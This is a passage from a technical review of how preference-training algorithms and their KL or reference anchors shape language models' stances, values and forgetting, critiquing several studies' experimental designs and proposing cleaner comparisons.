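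On-policy sampling therefore delays a shift in values more than it limits one. At GRPO's optimum, a rare stance that consistently earns higher reward would become dominant even with a typical KL penalty, but in a short run the policy may never sample it.

Shared weights could shorten the delay considerably. A model that almost never calls for an end to immigration may often criticize a particular visa scheme. If that criticism earns a higher reward, training makes it more probable and may also make broader opposition likely enough for the model to sample, at which point GRPO can reward it directly. Rad and colleagues give each type of response its own independent parameter, so their equation cannot represent this effect.

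Sampling also doesn't preserve the balance between two common stances. Rad and colleagues find that when several types of response are equally good, the one that was most likely at the start eventually crowds out the others. Suppose a model supports a proposal in 60% of its answers, opposes it in 30% and writes something incoherent in the remaining 10%, and the reward is 1 for any coherent answer and 0 otherwise. Both stances then have an advantage of 0.33. But the model samples supporting answers twice as often, so in this simple setting the update pushes the log-odds of supporting answers up twice as hard. The majority stance becomes more common even though both stances earn the same reward.

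Even a weak KL penalty could matter here. Two stances with equal advantages get the same multiplier in Vojnovic and Yun's formula, so the penalized optimum keeps their original ratio of two to one. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective restores that ratio if it drifts. However, the crowding-out result describes the end of unlimited training, and an accurate reward slows the crowding out because groups in which every answer is coherent produce no update.

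### How closely forgetting follows KL

Evidence that on-policy training preserves existing behaviour comes mostly from comparisons with SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT on responses from a larger model raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the test score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. The other tasks included two safety datasets, which are more closely related to values than mathematics is.

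The researchers attributed GRPO's limited forgetting to its use of responses written by the model itself. When they ran SFT on responses that the model had written at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched ordinary SFT on the trained task. The KL penalty was not responsible, since GRPO usually caused little forgetting without it. Group-relative advantages were not responsible either, because REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use them, also caused much less forgetting than SFT, though the model learned the new tasks less well.

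Responses that the original model wrote once, before training, did not have this effect. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after SFT on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions. Preference pairs written by the starting model, such as those in some of the SimPO runs, may therefore be a weaker anchor than they appear.

*Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across two small models, three training methods and three tasks, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The link was stronger in *RL's Razor*, where a fitted curve accounted for 71% of the variation in language models. The table gives some results from *Retaining by Doing*. KL(starting model ‖ trained model) is measured on the trained task, and forgetting is the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points.

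| Model and trained task | Method | KL | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | SFT on its own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| | SFT on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | SFT on its own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| | SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | SFT on its own answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
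| | SFT on a larger model's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Within each task, GRPO has both the lowest KL and the least forgetting, as *RL's Razor* would predict. But of the two versions of SFT, the one with the lower KL forgets more in every task. The relationship between KL and forgetting is even less consistent across tasks. GRPO on Countdown gave Qwen a KL of 34.9 and lowered its scores elsewhere by less than a point, while SFT on general knowledge gave the same model a KL of only 3.0 and lowered them by 14 points. A small KL therefore doesn't prove that a model has kept its other behaviour, particularly if developers measure KL only on the training prompts.

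Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give a theoretical account of why SFT and on-policy training differ. They model a policy as a mixture of an old behaviour with weight w and a new one with weight 1 − w. If the two never overlap and SFT uses examples only of the new behaviour, the part of its loss that depends on w is

ln [ 1 / (1 − w) ]

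The part of the SFT loss due to the old behaviour falls from 2.30 when that behaviour has a weight of 0.9 to zero when it has gone. SFT therefore removes the old behaviour even if the model already performs both perfectly, because giving any probability to the old one makes the new examples less likely.

For reinforcement learning, they assume that the policy moves toward a target distribution in which the old behaviour has a fixed share. The loss is then lowest when w equals that share, so training keeps the old behaviour. This offers limited reassurance about stances, because the assumed target already includes the old behaviour. With a KL penalty, the target is the penalized optimum, and at GRPO's optimum the less rewarded stance may appear in only 0.2% of answers. Without a penalty, the target need not include the old stance at all. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that TTT-Discover,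 a recent on-policy method, can similarly put all its probability on the better-rewarded behaviour if its KL anchor is too weak.

The forgetting experiments likewise never rewarded a model for giving up an old skill. They measured side effects, which on-policy training seems to keep small. A reward that favours one side of a political question would make the stance part of the trained task, and GRPO can greatly change how a model behaves on the task it is trained on. In *Retaining by Doing*, GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Countdown by 60 percentage points.

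## Do differences between algorithms come from the anchor or from other training choices?

Bhatia and colleagues trained models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on the same preference pairs and measured how far their stances moved on 11 topics. They started from Llama 3B and Qwen 4B models that they had fine-tuned on either WildChat or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. The preference pairs were synthetic too, with one response written to support a value and the other to oppose it. In the support-aligned runs the supporting response was always the chosen one, and in the oppose-aligned runs the opposing response was. The researchers also ran all three algorithms on standard preference datasets such as UltraFeedback.

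From the WildChat start, support-aligned DPO raised Llama 3B's support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 0.42, compared with 0.33 for SimPO and 0.04 for PPO. But the researchers trained DPO at twenty times the learning rate of the other two. That gap could explain why DPO moved stances furthest when training began from the WildChat model. It can't explain why PPO often moved stances further than DPO when training began from the Alpaca model. The reference term probably matters too, but only the experiment that varied PPO's penalty supports this directly.

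### Equal data, unequal learning rates

The table gives the settings that differ between the methods.

| | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10^−7 | 1 × 10^−5 | 5 × 10^−7 |
| Tie to the reference | KL coefficient 0.05 | beta 0.1 | none |
| Other settings | separate reward model | none | beta 2.0, gamma 0.5 |

The three methods otherwise shared the same schedule, with three passes over the data in batches of 32 and a learning rate that rose during the first 10% of training and then fell along a cosine curve. The synthetic dataset has 9,453 prompts, so three passes take about 886 updates. The published drift times fit this count for all three methods. They rise in steps of about 0.113, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 updates, which is about 0.113 of 886.

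For SimPO, Bhatia and colleagues follow the method's original paper, by Meng and colleagues, in their choice of learning rate and beta, which fall within the ranges used there. But Meng and colleagues made only one pass over the data, in batches of 128.

For DPO, Bhatia and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison and colleagues and *Zephyr* by Tunstall and colleagues. They also follow Ivison and colleagues in comparing datasets of equal size, using 60,908 pairs from each of the two standard preference datasets. Their DPO learning rate of 1 × 10^−5 is high compared with other runs. It is 20 times the rate Yuan and colleagues used for DPO on Llama-3-8B (5 × 10^−7) and 10 times the rate Çağatan and Akgün found worked for DPO on Pythia 1B (1 × 10^−6). It is also half the rate Bhatia and colleagues used for SFT, the stage they identify as the main source of a model's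 values.

### What a twentyfold gap can and can't explain

With an optimizer like Adam, the learning rate largely determines how far a weight can move in one step. The average rate under this schedule is half the peak, so a weight pushed in the same direction at all 886 updates would move by about 0.0044 in the DPO run and 0.0002 in the SimPO run. Moving the weight as far with SimPO would take about 17,700 updates, or 60 passes over the data.

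The drift times suggest that SimPO's training ended before the model's stances had finished shifting. In the support-aligned runs from the WildChat start, SimPO raised Llama 3B's support by at least 0.15 on six topics. On four of them, support came close to its peak only after at least 90% of the run, when the schedule had cut the learning rate to about 3% of its maximum. For immigration, one of the four, the paper's main text gives SimPO a drift time of 0.34, but its full results give 1.00. With DPO, support came close to its peak on all six topics between 45% and 56% of the way through. A longer SimPO run would probably have moved the stances on those four topics further.

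SimPO and PPO had the same learning rate, so it can't explain the difference between their results. In the support-aligned runs, SimPO raised support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 0.33 and PPO by 0.04. The same nominal rate can still produce different amounts of movement. Every SimPO update compares 32 supporting texts with 32 opposing ones, and the labels always favour the same side. PPO gets a single score for each response it samples, so its gradients are noisier and more of its updates cancel out. The order DPO, SimPO, PPO could therefore appear even if the reference model had no effect, with DPO first because of its learning rate and PPO last because of its noisier gradients.

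But the algorithms don't always rank in this order. In the oppose-aligned runs from the Alpaca start, PPO raised opposition more than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics, despite its lower learning rate. (The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama 3B and Qwen 4B from this start, probably through a copying error, so the figures describe at most one of the two models.) On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, while DPO raised it by only 0.01. A high learning rate allows large changes to a model, but whether its stances change depends on the data and the model's starting point.

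### PPO: the penalty, the samples or the reward model?

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small drift to the KL penalty, and they tested this by varying the penalty's coefficient. A large coefficient left stances almost unchanged, and a smaller one allowed more drift. This is the paper's best evidence for anchoring, because the strength of the penalty tying the model to the reference changed while the data, starting model and algorithm stayed the same. They measured the share of supporting answers on abortion, immigration and climate change, for Llama 3B from the WildChat start.

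The KL coefficient of 0.05 may not be what held the model in place in the main runs. At PPO's optimum, the reward difference between two responses is divided by the coefficient and added to their log-odds, so a 1-point lead adds 20 nats. A lead that large is plausible because the reward model was trained on pairs in which one response was written to support a value and the other to oppose it. With that lead, an SFT model that opposed immigration in 3% of its answers would come to oppose it in nearly all of them. But from the WildChat start, opposition rose by only 0.08. Either the run ended far from its optimum, or the reward model gave opposing answers little advantage over the answers the policy was writing.

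The run that started from Alpaca supports the same conclusion. With the same coefficient, learning rate and number of updates, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. The penalty could still have been weaker in practice if the reward model for that run spread its scores more widely, because the coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Otherwise, something about the starting model must explain the difference.

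On-policy sampling is one possible explanation. Fine-tuning lowered the Llama 3B base model's opposition to immigration by 0.26 on WildChat and 0.15 on Alpaca, so the Alpaca model started PPO with opposition 0.11 higher. Three passes over the prompts produce about 28,400 responses, or 2,600 per topic if the topics are equally common. At the starting rates, PPO would have sampled roughly 280 more answers opposing immigration from the Alpaca model than from the WildChat model, giving it more chances to reward them.

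Sampling can't explain every case, though. From the WildChat start, oppose-aligned DPO lowered support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 0.34, so the SFT model must have supported them with a probability of at least 0.34. That gave support-aligned PPO plenty of supporting answers to reward. Support also had room to rise, since support-aligned DPO raised it by 0.42, but PPO raised it by only 0.04.

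The reward model is a more promising explanation. The WildChat starting model gave mostly neutral answers on some topics. On abortion, the neutral share must have been at least 0.86, because support-aligned DPO later reduced it by that much. The synthetic pairs contrast supporting responses with opposing ones, so they give the reward model little evidence about how to score neutral ones. If it scored neutral and supporting answers about equally, the reward would not have pushed PPO to replace one with the other, whatever the KL coefficient. The Alpaca run on immigration fits this explanation. Support fell by 0.35, opposition rose by 0.37 and the neutral share hardly moved, so the shift was mainly between the two kinds of answer that the reward model had learned to tell apart.

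DPO and SimPO train directly on synthetic responses written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct that take a side, so they do not depend on a reward model's estimated score for neutral answers. A policy can learn to take a side from these responses even if it seldom did so before.

The reward model may also have been poor in general. It was trained for one pass over the data in batches of 128, or about 74 updates. That could be enough to distinguish texts that openly take opposite sides, but accuracy on such pairs would not measure how it ranks a refusal.

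A researcher could tell these causes apart without further training by sampling 16 answers to each question from the SFT model, keeping the one that the reward model scores highest, and measuring its stance. This method has no KL penalty, and by the usual formula the KL divergence from the SFT model is at most 1.84 nats. If the selected answers were much more supportive, the reward model would be scoring supportive answers higher, and PPO training would have failed to produce them. If they were as neutral as before, the reward model would be the cause, and training it on pairs that include neutral responses would be a better remedy than weakening the penalty.

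### DPO: a smaller beta and less drift

In the usual theory of DPO, a smaller beta allows the policy to move further from its reference. Bhatia and colleagues report the reverse, writing that a smaller beta gives "a lower drift magnitude as the model adheres more closely to the reference policy", and cite their own sweep of beta. Like the PPO sweep, that sweep shows the share of supporting answers on three topics for Llama 3B from the WildChat start.

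The result and the theory could both be right. The theory describes the optimum, but in a short training run a smaller beta also weakens the early gradients.

Adam should remove most of the effect of a weaker early gradient. Its updates depend on the gradient's absolute size only when that size is close to a small constant, usually 10^−8, added to avoid dividing by zero. A gradient with a total length of 1, spread evenly over 3 billion weights, gives each weight about 2 × 10^−5. A tenth of that is still 200 times the constant. If the DPO runs used Adam, as the SFT and PPO runs did, a weaker early gradient is unlikely to explain the sweep by itself.

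A more plausible reason is that the share of supporting answers doesn't measure distance from the reference. The weights on training pairs fade more slowly with a smaller beta, so at a learning rate of 1 × 10^−5, a run with a smaller beta could keep changing the model long after a run with a larger beta had slowed. Some of that change might make both responses in a pair less likely and shift probability to texts outside the dataset, including vague or broken texts that GPT-4o would probably often label neutral. The model would then have a larger KL divergence from its reference but a smaller rise in support, so a plot of support alone would make it look better anchored.

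Measuring KL at each value of beta would decide between these accounts. If KL falls along with stance drift as beta decreases, the runs with a small beta learned less. If KL rises while stance drift falls, the paper's statement about adhering to the reference is wrong, even though its measurements are right.

Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO mainly amplifies stances the SFT model already favours, because the gradient is strongest when the preferred response already has a high probability. But DPO gives every pair the same weight at the first step, so the loss doesn't favour stances that are already likely. Their abortion results don't show this pattern either. Starting from the WildChat model, oppose-aligned DPO raised the probability of opposition by 0.90, so it began at 0.10 or less and ended at 0.90 or more. On immigration, opposition rose by 0.46, slightly less than the 0.53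 rise in support in the other run. Rare stances may be harder to teach on some topics, but the reference term doesn't make them harder to teach in general.

### SimPO: a margin that made little difference

Of the paper's explanations, the one for SimPO had the least support in its own tests. Bhatia and colleagues suggested that the target margin, gamma, kept the drift modest, but when they varied gamma, the drift remained much the same.

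This is unsurprising given the loss. When the two responses are equally likely per token, raising gamma from 0 to 1 raises the pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.73, and an optimizer like Adam cancels much of the difference. The late peak in support also doesn't look like the result of a model that stopped learning because its pairs had reached their target. A low learning rate and a short run explain both observations better.

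Even so, the learning rate was high enough for SimPO to change the model. The researchers tested their models on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Llama 3B scored 73.7% after SFT on Alpaca. The oppose-aligned runs lowered this to 72.5% with PPO, 69.9% with DPO and 63.5% with SimPO. The losses were smaller when the runs started from SFT on WildChat, at most 3.3 points.

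If the printed stance figures for the Alpaca start belong to Llama 3B, the methods' order by change in immigration stance is the reverse of their order by damage to HellaSwag scores. SimPO damaged HellaSwag scores the most and left opposition to immigration almost unchanged, at −0.02, while PPO damaged them the least and raised opposition by 0.37. SimPO's small change in stance would then be poor evidence that the model stayed near its starting point. SimPO has no reference term, so the model may have moved far in ways the stance measure doesn't capture.

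### A comparison that could separate the causes

A fair comparison needs a separate learning-rate search for each of the three methods, because a rate that suits one loss can work badly with another. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, SimPO over-optimized on Pythia 1B at 1 × 10^−6, a tenth of the rate that Bhatia and colleagues used for DPO. Each search should have the same number of trials and use a criterion other than stance drift, such as the quality of answers to ordinary prompts. The results should include every rate tried, since the best rate for quality may not be the best for changing a stance.

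The runs should also have equal numbers of updates, as they did here, and researchers should repeat each one with several random seeds. For PPO, they should report the number of gradient steps per batch and the reward model's scores for supporting, neutral and opposing answers to the same questions.

Researchers could then plot stance drift against KL divergence from the SFT model at each checkpoint. They should measure KL on responses that the current policy writes to the evaluation questions, not on the dataset's own responses or as an average over all training prompts. If DPO and SimPO had the same stance drift at the same KL, DPO's larger drift in the original experiment would mean only that it had moved further from the SFT model.

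A second plot, of stance drift against preference accuracy, would show how far learning from the pairs spreads to the model's own answers. For every method, preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred text a higher length-averaged log-probability. Suppose two models both rank 80% of the pairs correctly, but only one has changed its answers about immigration. The other may have learned to recognise the preferred text without learning to write like it. A model can also learn to write like the preferred text without learning to rank the pairs correctly.

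Some of the drift does not come from the labels. DPO from the WildChat start lowered the neutral share on immigration by 0.51 in the support-aligned run and by 0.40 in the oppose-aligned run, so training on opinionated text made the model more opinionated whichever side the labels favoured. A control run with randomly assigned labels would measure this effect for each algorithm.

To isolate the effect of the reference term, researchers would have to vary it and the learning rate independently. The table shows which combinations of the two Bhatia and colleagues tested.

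| Change to the loss | Learning rate 5 × 10^−7 | Learning rate 1 × 10^−5 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with different KL coefficients | tested | not tested |
| DPO with different values of beta | not tested | tested |
| DPO without the reference margin | not tested | not tested |
| SimPO with different values of gamma | tested | not tested |
| SimPO with a reference margin added | not tested | not tested |

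The third and fifth rows matter most because they change only whether the loss contains a reference. For SimPO, the added term would be the reference model's per-token margin, which keeps length normalization the same in both versions. Suppose DPO raised support by 0.50 at the higher learning rate and 0.10 at the lower one, and removing the reference margin changed these to 0.55 and 0.12. The learning rate would then account for about 0.4 of the drift and the reference term for 0.05 at most. If removing the margin instead raised the lower figure from 0.10 to 0.40, the anchor would be preventing most of the drift at the lower learning rate.

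The KL plot would show how the anchor works. A reference term might reduce drift only by keeping a run's total KL low. In that case, stopping an unanchored run early would have the same effect, as Gao and colleagues found for reward under PPO. Or the reference term might preserve stances better than unanchored training at the same KL, which would be a stronger reason to use it.

Other researchers have carried out parts of this design. Chen and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues altered DPO's reference margin, but they measured rankings and answer quality. The 2024 scaling-law study of direct alignment algorithms measured win rates. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring values by linking the choice of fine-tuning objective to safety, robustness and persona drift, but a model's persona can change without changing its position on an issue such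 as immigration.

The missing run that would take the least compute is DPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7 on the existing synthetic pairs, which would require another 886 updates of a three-billion-parameter model. In the support-aligned setting from the WildChat start, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. If DPO at the lower rate also raised support by about 0.15, the learning rate would be enough to explain the gap. If it still raised support by about 0.53, the difference would have to come from the losses.

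## What do other training pipelines and studies show about preference training and values?

Other studies confirm that preference training can change a model's values a great deal, but their results differ on which algorithm changes values most. Each comparison below changes the training stage, the data or the whole algorithm, rather than only the strength of the reference term, so we have to infer what the results imply about anchoring.

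### Values at each stage of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released the data and a checkpoint for every stage of training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used these checkpoints to track how the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct changed, and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

Their test has 43,960 queries, each of which sets two values from a list of 265 against each other. For every query, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 example responses, ranging from strongly against each value to strongly in favour of it. A judge model used these examples to rate Olmo's response from 0 to 6 on both values, and the higher-rated value won. The researchers then gave each value a score by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the wins and losses, much as developers do with preference pairs.

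They tested the base model and the checkpoints after each of four successive training stages: SFT on reasoning data, SFT on instructions, DPO and reinforcement learning. The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during reasoning SFT, and least during reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues attribute most of the change during DPO to a lower tendency to refuse. A refusal can count as strong support for a value such as intellectual property rights, so when a model refuses less often, such values lose more queries to competing values, even if the model's other answers stay the same. The researchers therefore built a second test with queries and example responses meant to avoid refusals. Changes in values still correlated with refusal in this test, though less strongly, so the model's safety-related values seem to move together even when it has no reason to refuse.

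These results show that DPO's reference term doesn't keep a model's values fixed in a full-scale pipeline. DPO also plays a larger role here than in the work of Bhatia and colleagues, who trace most of a model's values to SFT. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which examined how Olmo 3 checkpoints choose between risky options, is closer to their view. It suggests that the initial SFT stage may be the main source of the difference between the Instruct models and the Think models, which reason at length before answering.

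The strength of the reference term in a DPO stage is hard to judge from beta alone, because it also depends on whether the loss sums or averages the log-ratio over tokens. *WildTrace* (2026) describes another team's DPO run on the Olmo 3 Instruct SFT model, using the public preference data, a learning rate of 1 × 10^−6 and a beta of 5. In the ordinary DPO loss, which sums over tokens, a beta of 5 would be extremely strict: a pair's weight would fall to 0.12 after its margin grew by only 0.4 nats. In a version that averages over tokens, the margin for a pair of 200-token responses would have to grow by 80 nats, 200 times as much, to reach the same weight.

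### Why reinforcement learning changed so little

The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning barely changed Olmo's values because its rewards were all verifiable, such as a point for a correct answer in mathematics. There is no direct reason for these rewards to favour one value over another.

A KL penalty is a less likely explanation for the small change. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the team's reinforcement learning method as an extension of GRPO, where the penalty is optional. The run may therefore have had no penalty, and one of the usual size would have been too weak to protect a value against a reward that consistently favoured another. On-policy sampling may have helped limit the change, since it tends to keep side effects small.

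Longer training can produce larger side effects, though. The Olmo team reports average scores on safety benchmarks for its Think models:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The last column shows Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, for which the team extended the same reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300. The first 750 steps raised the safety score by 3.5 points, and the next 1,550 raised it by 14.8. Reinforcement learning changed this model's safety score far more than DPO did, whereas DPO had the larger effect on the Instruct model's value rankings. These results involve different measures and models that differ in size and training data, but the small effect of reinforcement learning on the Instruct model may partly reflect when its run ended.

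The table also shows that DPO raised safety slightly, whereas it lowered safety-related values in the Instruct model. Both stages used DPO, but the developers used separate preference datasets for the two kinds of model. If the two measures capture the same thing, the direction of the change depended on the data.

### Reversing the labels

A smaller experiment on the Olmo Instruct model comes closer to testing what resists a change in values. The researchers trained the SFT model twice on a subset of the DPO data, once with the original labels and once with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The original labels lowered safety-related values, and the swapped labels raised them by a larger amount. The researchers conclude that making this model safer is easier than undoing the safety it learned in SFT.

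The reference term can't explain this asymmetry by itself. DPO starts every pair at the same weight, so the first gradients in the two runs are exact opposites. After that, a gain of 10 nats reduces the weight by the same amount in both runs, whichever response the SFT model preferred.

The resistance must therefore come from the model itself, or from how the test measures its answers. The SFT weights may let training strengthen refusals across many prompts at once, while training against refusal has to overcome what the model learned from thousands of safety examples. The starting weights would then act as an anchor under SimPO as well as DPO. However, this evidence comes from one comparison on one model.

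DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data made the Olmo SFT model less safe, even though the chosen responses in that dataset are generally safer than the rejected ones. The researchers attribute this to the chosen responses being much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself.

The DPO loss allows this because it doesn't cover responses outside the pairs, such as the model's own refusals. A KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy should resist such a change, because the reference model would still give those refusals a high probability. Nobody has tested this on the harmlessness data, but the prediction fits Song and colleagues' finding that adding such a penalty to DPO kept the policy closer to its reference.

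The values in the SFT model also make a later preference run harder to interpret. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) tries to remove this problem before DPO. It samples 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 SFT data, uses a judge model to flag any relevant to at least one of 66 values, and discards those. It then trains its own SFT checkpoints on 19,748 of the remaining examples. The resulting reference model still has whatever values the base model learned in pretraining, but SFT should have added few new ones.

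### Moving a preference that SFT has already taught

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provide the most direct evidence on how much of an existing preference remains after different kinds of training. They used OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with answers broken down by demographic group. They kept only questions that the majorities of two groups answered differently, such as 200 for Democrats and Republicans.

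The researchers reworded half of the material to create training data, with 25 variants of each training question. They varied the share of examples that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Their agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group's majority, out of those that match either group's. A score of 0.5 means the model matches each group's majority equally often.

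In one experiment, they used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each version further on every mixture. A second round of SFT brought all eleven to an even score when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started. It brought the most partisan versions to an even score only when a clear majority of the answers in the data came from the other side.

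The formula for DPO's optimal margin predicts this, since with balanced labels the model should keep its reference model's odds. SFT has no reference term, so its optimum reproduces the proportions in the new data.

The answers here are single option numbers, so a pair's margin is also the log-odds of the two stances. The table shows, for two illustrative values of beta, what share of the labels must favour the opposing answer for the optimum to be an even split.

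| Starting probability of the preferred answer | SFT | DPO, beta 0.1 | DPO, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 99% | 50% | 61% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 67% | 97% |

The match supports the idea that DPO's reference term preserves stances, but a short training run could also leave strong preferences partly in place. Removing the reference margin from the loss would separate the two explanations. With balanced labels, the optimum without that margin is an even split, so if the model still kept its old preference, something other than the reference term would be the cause.

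The same formula also explains why DPO is a poor way to keep a model neutral when the labels are uneven. If a model starts out equally likely to favour either side, and the labels favour one side 60% of the time, then at a beta of 0.1 the optimal model favours that side 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that all five training paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data on questions the training covered, and that paths ending in DPO did so more than those ending in GRPO. SFT alone also exaggerated it strongly. They checked that this wasn't just because they counted only each model's most likely answer.

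Paths ending in GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, particularly SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, which also preserved most of an existing preference. For some partisan starting models, no mixture of data restored an even score on paths that included GRPO.

The researchers attribute this to GRPO learning only from differences in reward within a group. If a model gives its less favoured answer 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain that answer, and the other groups produce no update, whichever answer the data now favours. DPO tends to make a model more confident, so a later GRPO stage would have even fewer groups containing both answers.

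The small exaggeration under GRPO is therefore weak evidence that GRPO represents opinions fairly. The earlier stages in those runs used balanced data, so a model that changed little would stay near neutral. When the model started with a strong preference, the same tendency to change little preserved the imbalance. This anchoring comes from sampling and doesn't require a reference model.

When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores followed the proportions in the data fairly closely instead of exaggerating them. A study that tests only immediate answers could therefore overstate how one-sided a model will be in use.

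Two models with the same score can differ in how easily they change. On the party questions, the researchers tried several interventions on the trained Llama models, including one at inference time that they call Override. Among models with two training stages, Override flipped 58% of answers in those that were neutral after both stages and 10% in those that went from neutral to Republican. It flipped only 2% in those that were already Republican after the first stage and stayed Republican after the second.

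### DPO and GRPO on the same human ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and GRPO using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants rated responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, and the researchers used the ratings for two of them, toxicity and emotional awareness, in training. They trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, chosen partly because the models lacked the usual safety training. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers, agreeing with human experts 85% of the time.

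DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GRPO lowered it by 0.020. DPO raised the share of emotionally aware answers by 8.4 percentage points and GRPO by 2.9. The researchers conclude that DPO is the better method for training on several values at once.

However, DPO learned from pairs of responses in which people had rated one higher than the other, while GRPO learned from a single number for each response, ranging from 0 if a rater strongly agreed that it was toxic to 1.0 if the rater strongly disagreed. During GRPO training, the model generates new responses that no participant had rated, and the paper's formulas don't show how these get their numbers. If each one inherited the rating attached to its prompt, all the responses to that prompt would have the same reward and GRPO would learn nothing from them.

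GRPO seems to have hardly changed the models, judging by their general knowledge scores. On 1,000 MMLU questions, it moved the scores of six of the models by at most 0.2 percentage points, while DPO on the same combined ratings moved them by between −1.3 and +2.2 points. A strong anchor could explain this, since GRPO's loss included a KL term, but so could a weak or uninformative reward. The researchers didn't vary the KL term, so we can't separate the two explanations.

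In their DPO runs, the change in toxicity depended on how the ratings were used. Several people rated most responses, and they disagreed about 85% of them. Training on every individual toxicity rating lowered toxicity by 0.242. Using the majority's rating lowered it by 0.158, and keeping only responses on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039. The largest and smallest reductions differ by 0.203, more than the 0.139 gap between DPO and GRPO.

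Some of this comes from having less data, since few responses had unanimous ratings. But averaging the ratings, which also leaves one rating per response, lowered toxicity by 0.229, much more than majority voting did. Losing information about how strongly people disagreed probably accounts for part of the difference.

The choice of raters mattered less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 percentage points.

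### The opposite ranking on social bias

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) found in *BiasGRPO* that GRPO changed models more than DPO or PPO did. They trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model with no earlier preference training, to give less biased answers to 20,999 prompts. DPO learned from favourable and unfavourable completions, most of them written by other language models, while PPO and GRPO learned from a small reward model that scored bias. All three used a learning rate of 10^−6 for three passes over the data, so this comparison avoids one of the problems in Bhatia and colleagues' comparison.

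The table shows results for Phi-2 and a second model on two of the tests. BOLD measures toxicity in open-ended text, so lower is better. BBQ measures how often a model identifies questions that can't be answered without relying on a stereotype, so higher is better.

| Model and test | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| Phi-2, BBQ | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
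| Llama 3.2 3B, BOLD | 0.0169 | 0.0168 | 0.0168 | 0.0125 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BBQ | 48.7% | 48.3% | 48.7% | 47.2% |

GRPO produced the largest change in every row, including the last, where it was for the worse. The BOLD scores started low, so the absolute differences are small.

Reddy and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker result to its inability to explore, because its training curve levelled off early. The curve plots the gap in log-probability between the favourable and unfavourable completions. But their "DPO" is IPO, a variant whose loss is lowest when this gap exceeds the reference model's gap by a fixed amount, so the loss is designed to produce an early plateau. The plateau could mean that the policy had reached its target and that a smaller beta would have let it move further.

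The contrast between PPO and GRPO may also involve the anchor, because only GRPO standardises its rewards. The rewards in the PPO run had an average standard deviation of 0.14, so if both runs had used the same KL coefficient, PPO's penalty would have been about seven times as strong as GRPO's relative to the spread of the rewards. The researchers don't report the strength of the penalty for either method, or of the regularisation in IPO, so we can't tell how much the anchor contributed. They attribute the contrast to PPO's value model, whose predictions improved little during training.

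Their test of group size is easier to interpret because it uses only one algorithm. Raising the number of responses per prompt from two to eight lowered Phi-2's BOLD score from 0.0243 to 0.0124 and raised its BBQ score from 27.8% to 37.8%. Vojnovic and Yun's theory predicts a change in this direction, since larger groups bring GRPO's optimum closer to the response with the highest reward. Larger groups also provide more samples, and so more chances to find a good answer.

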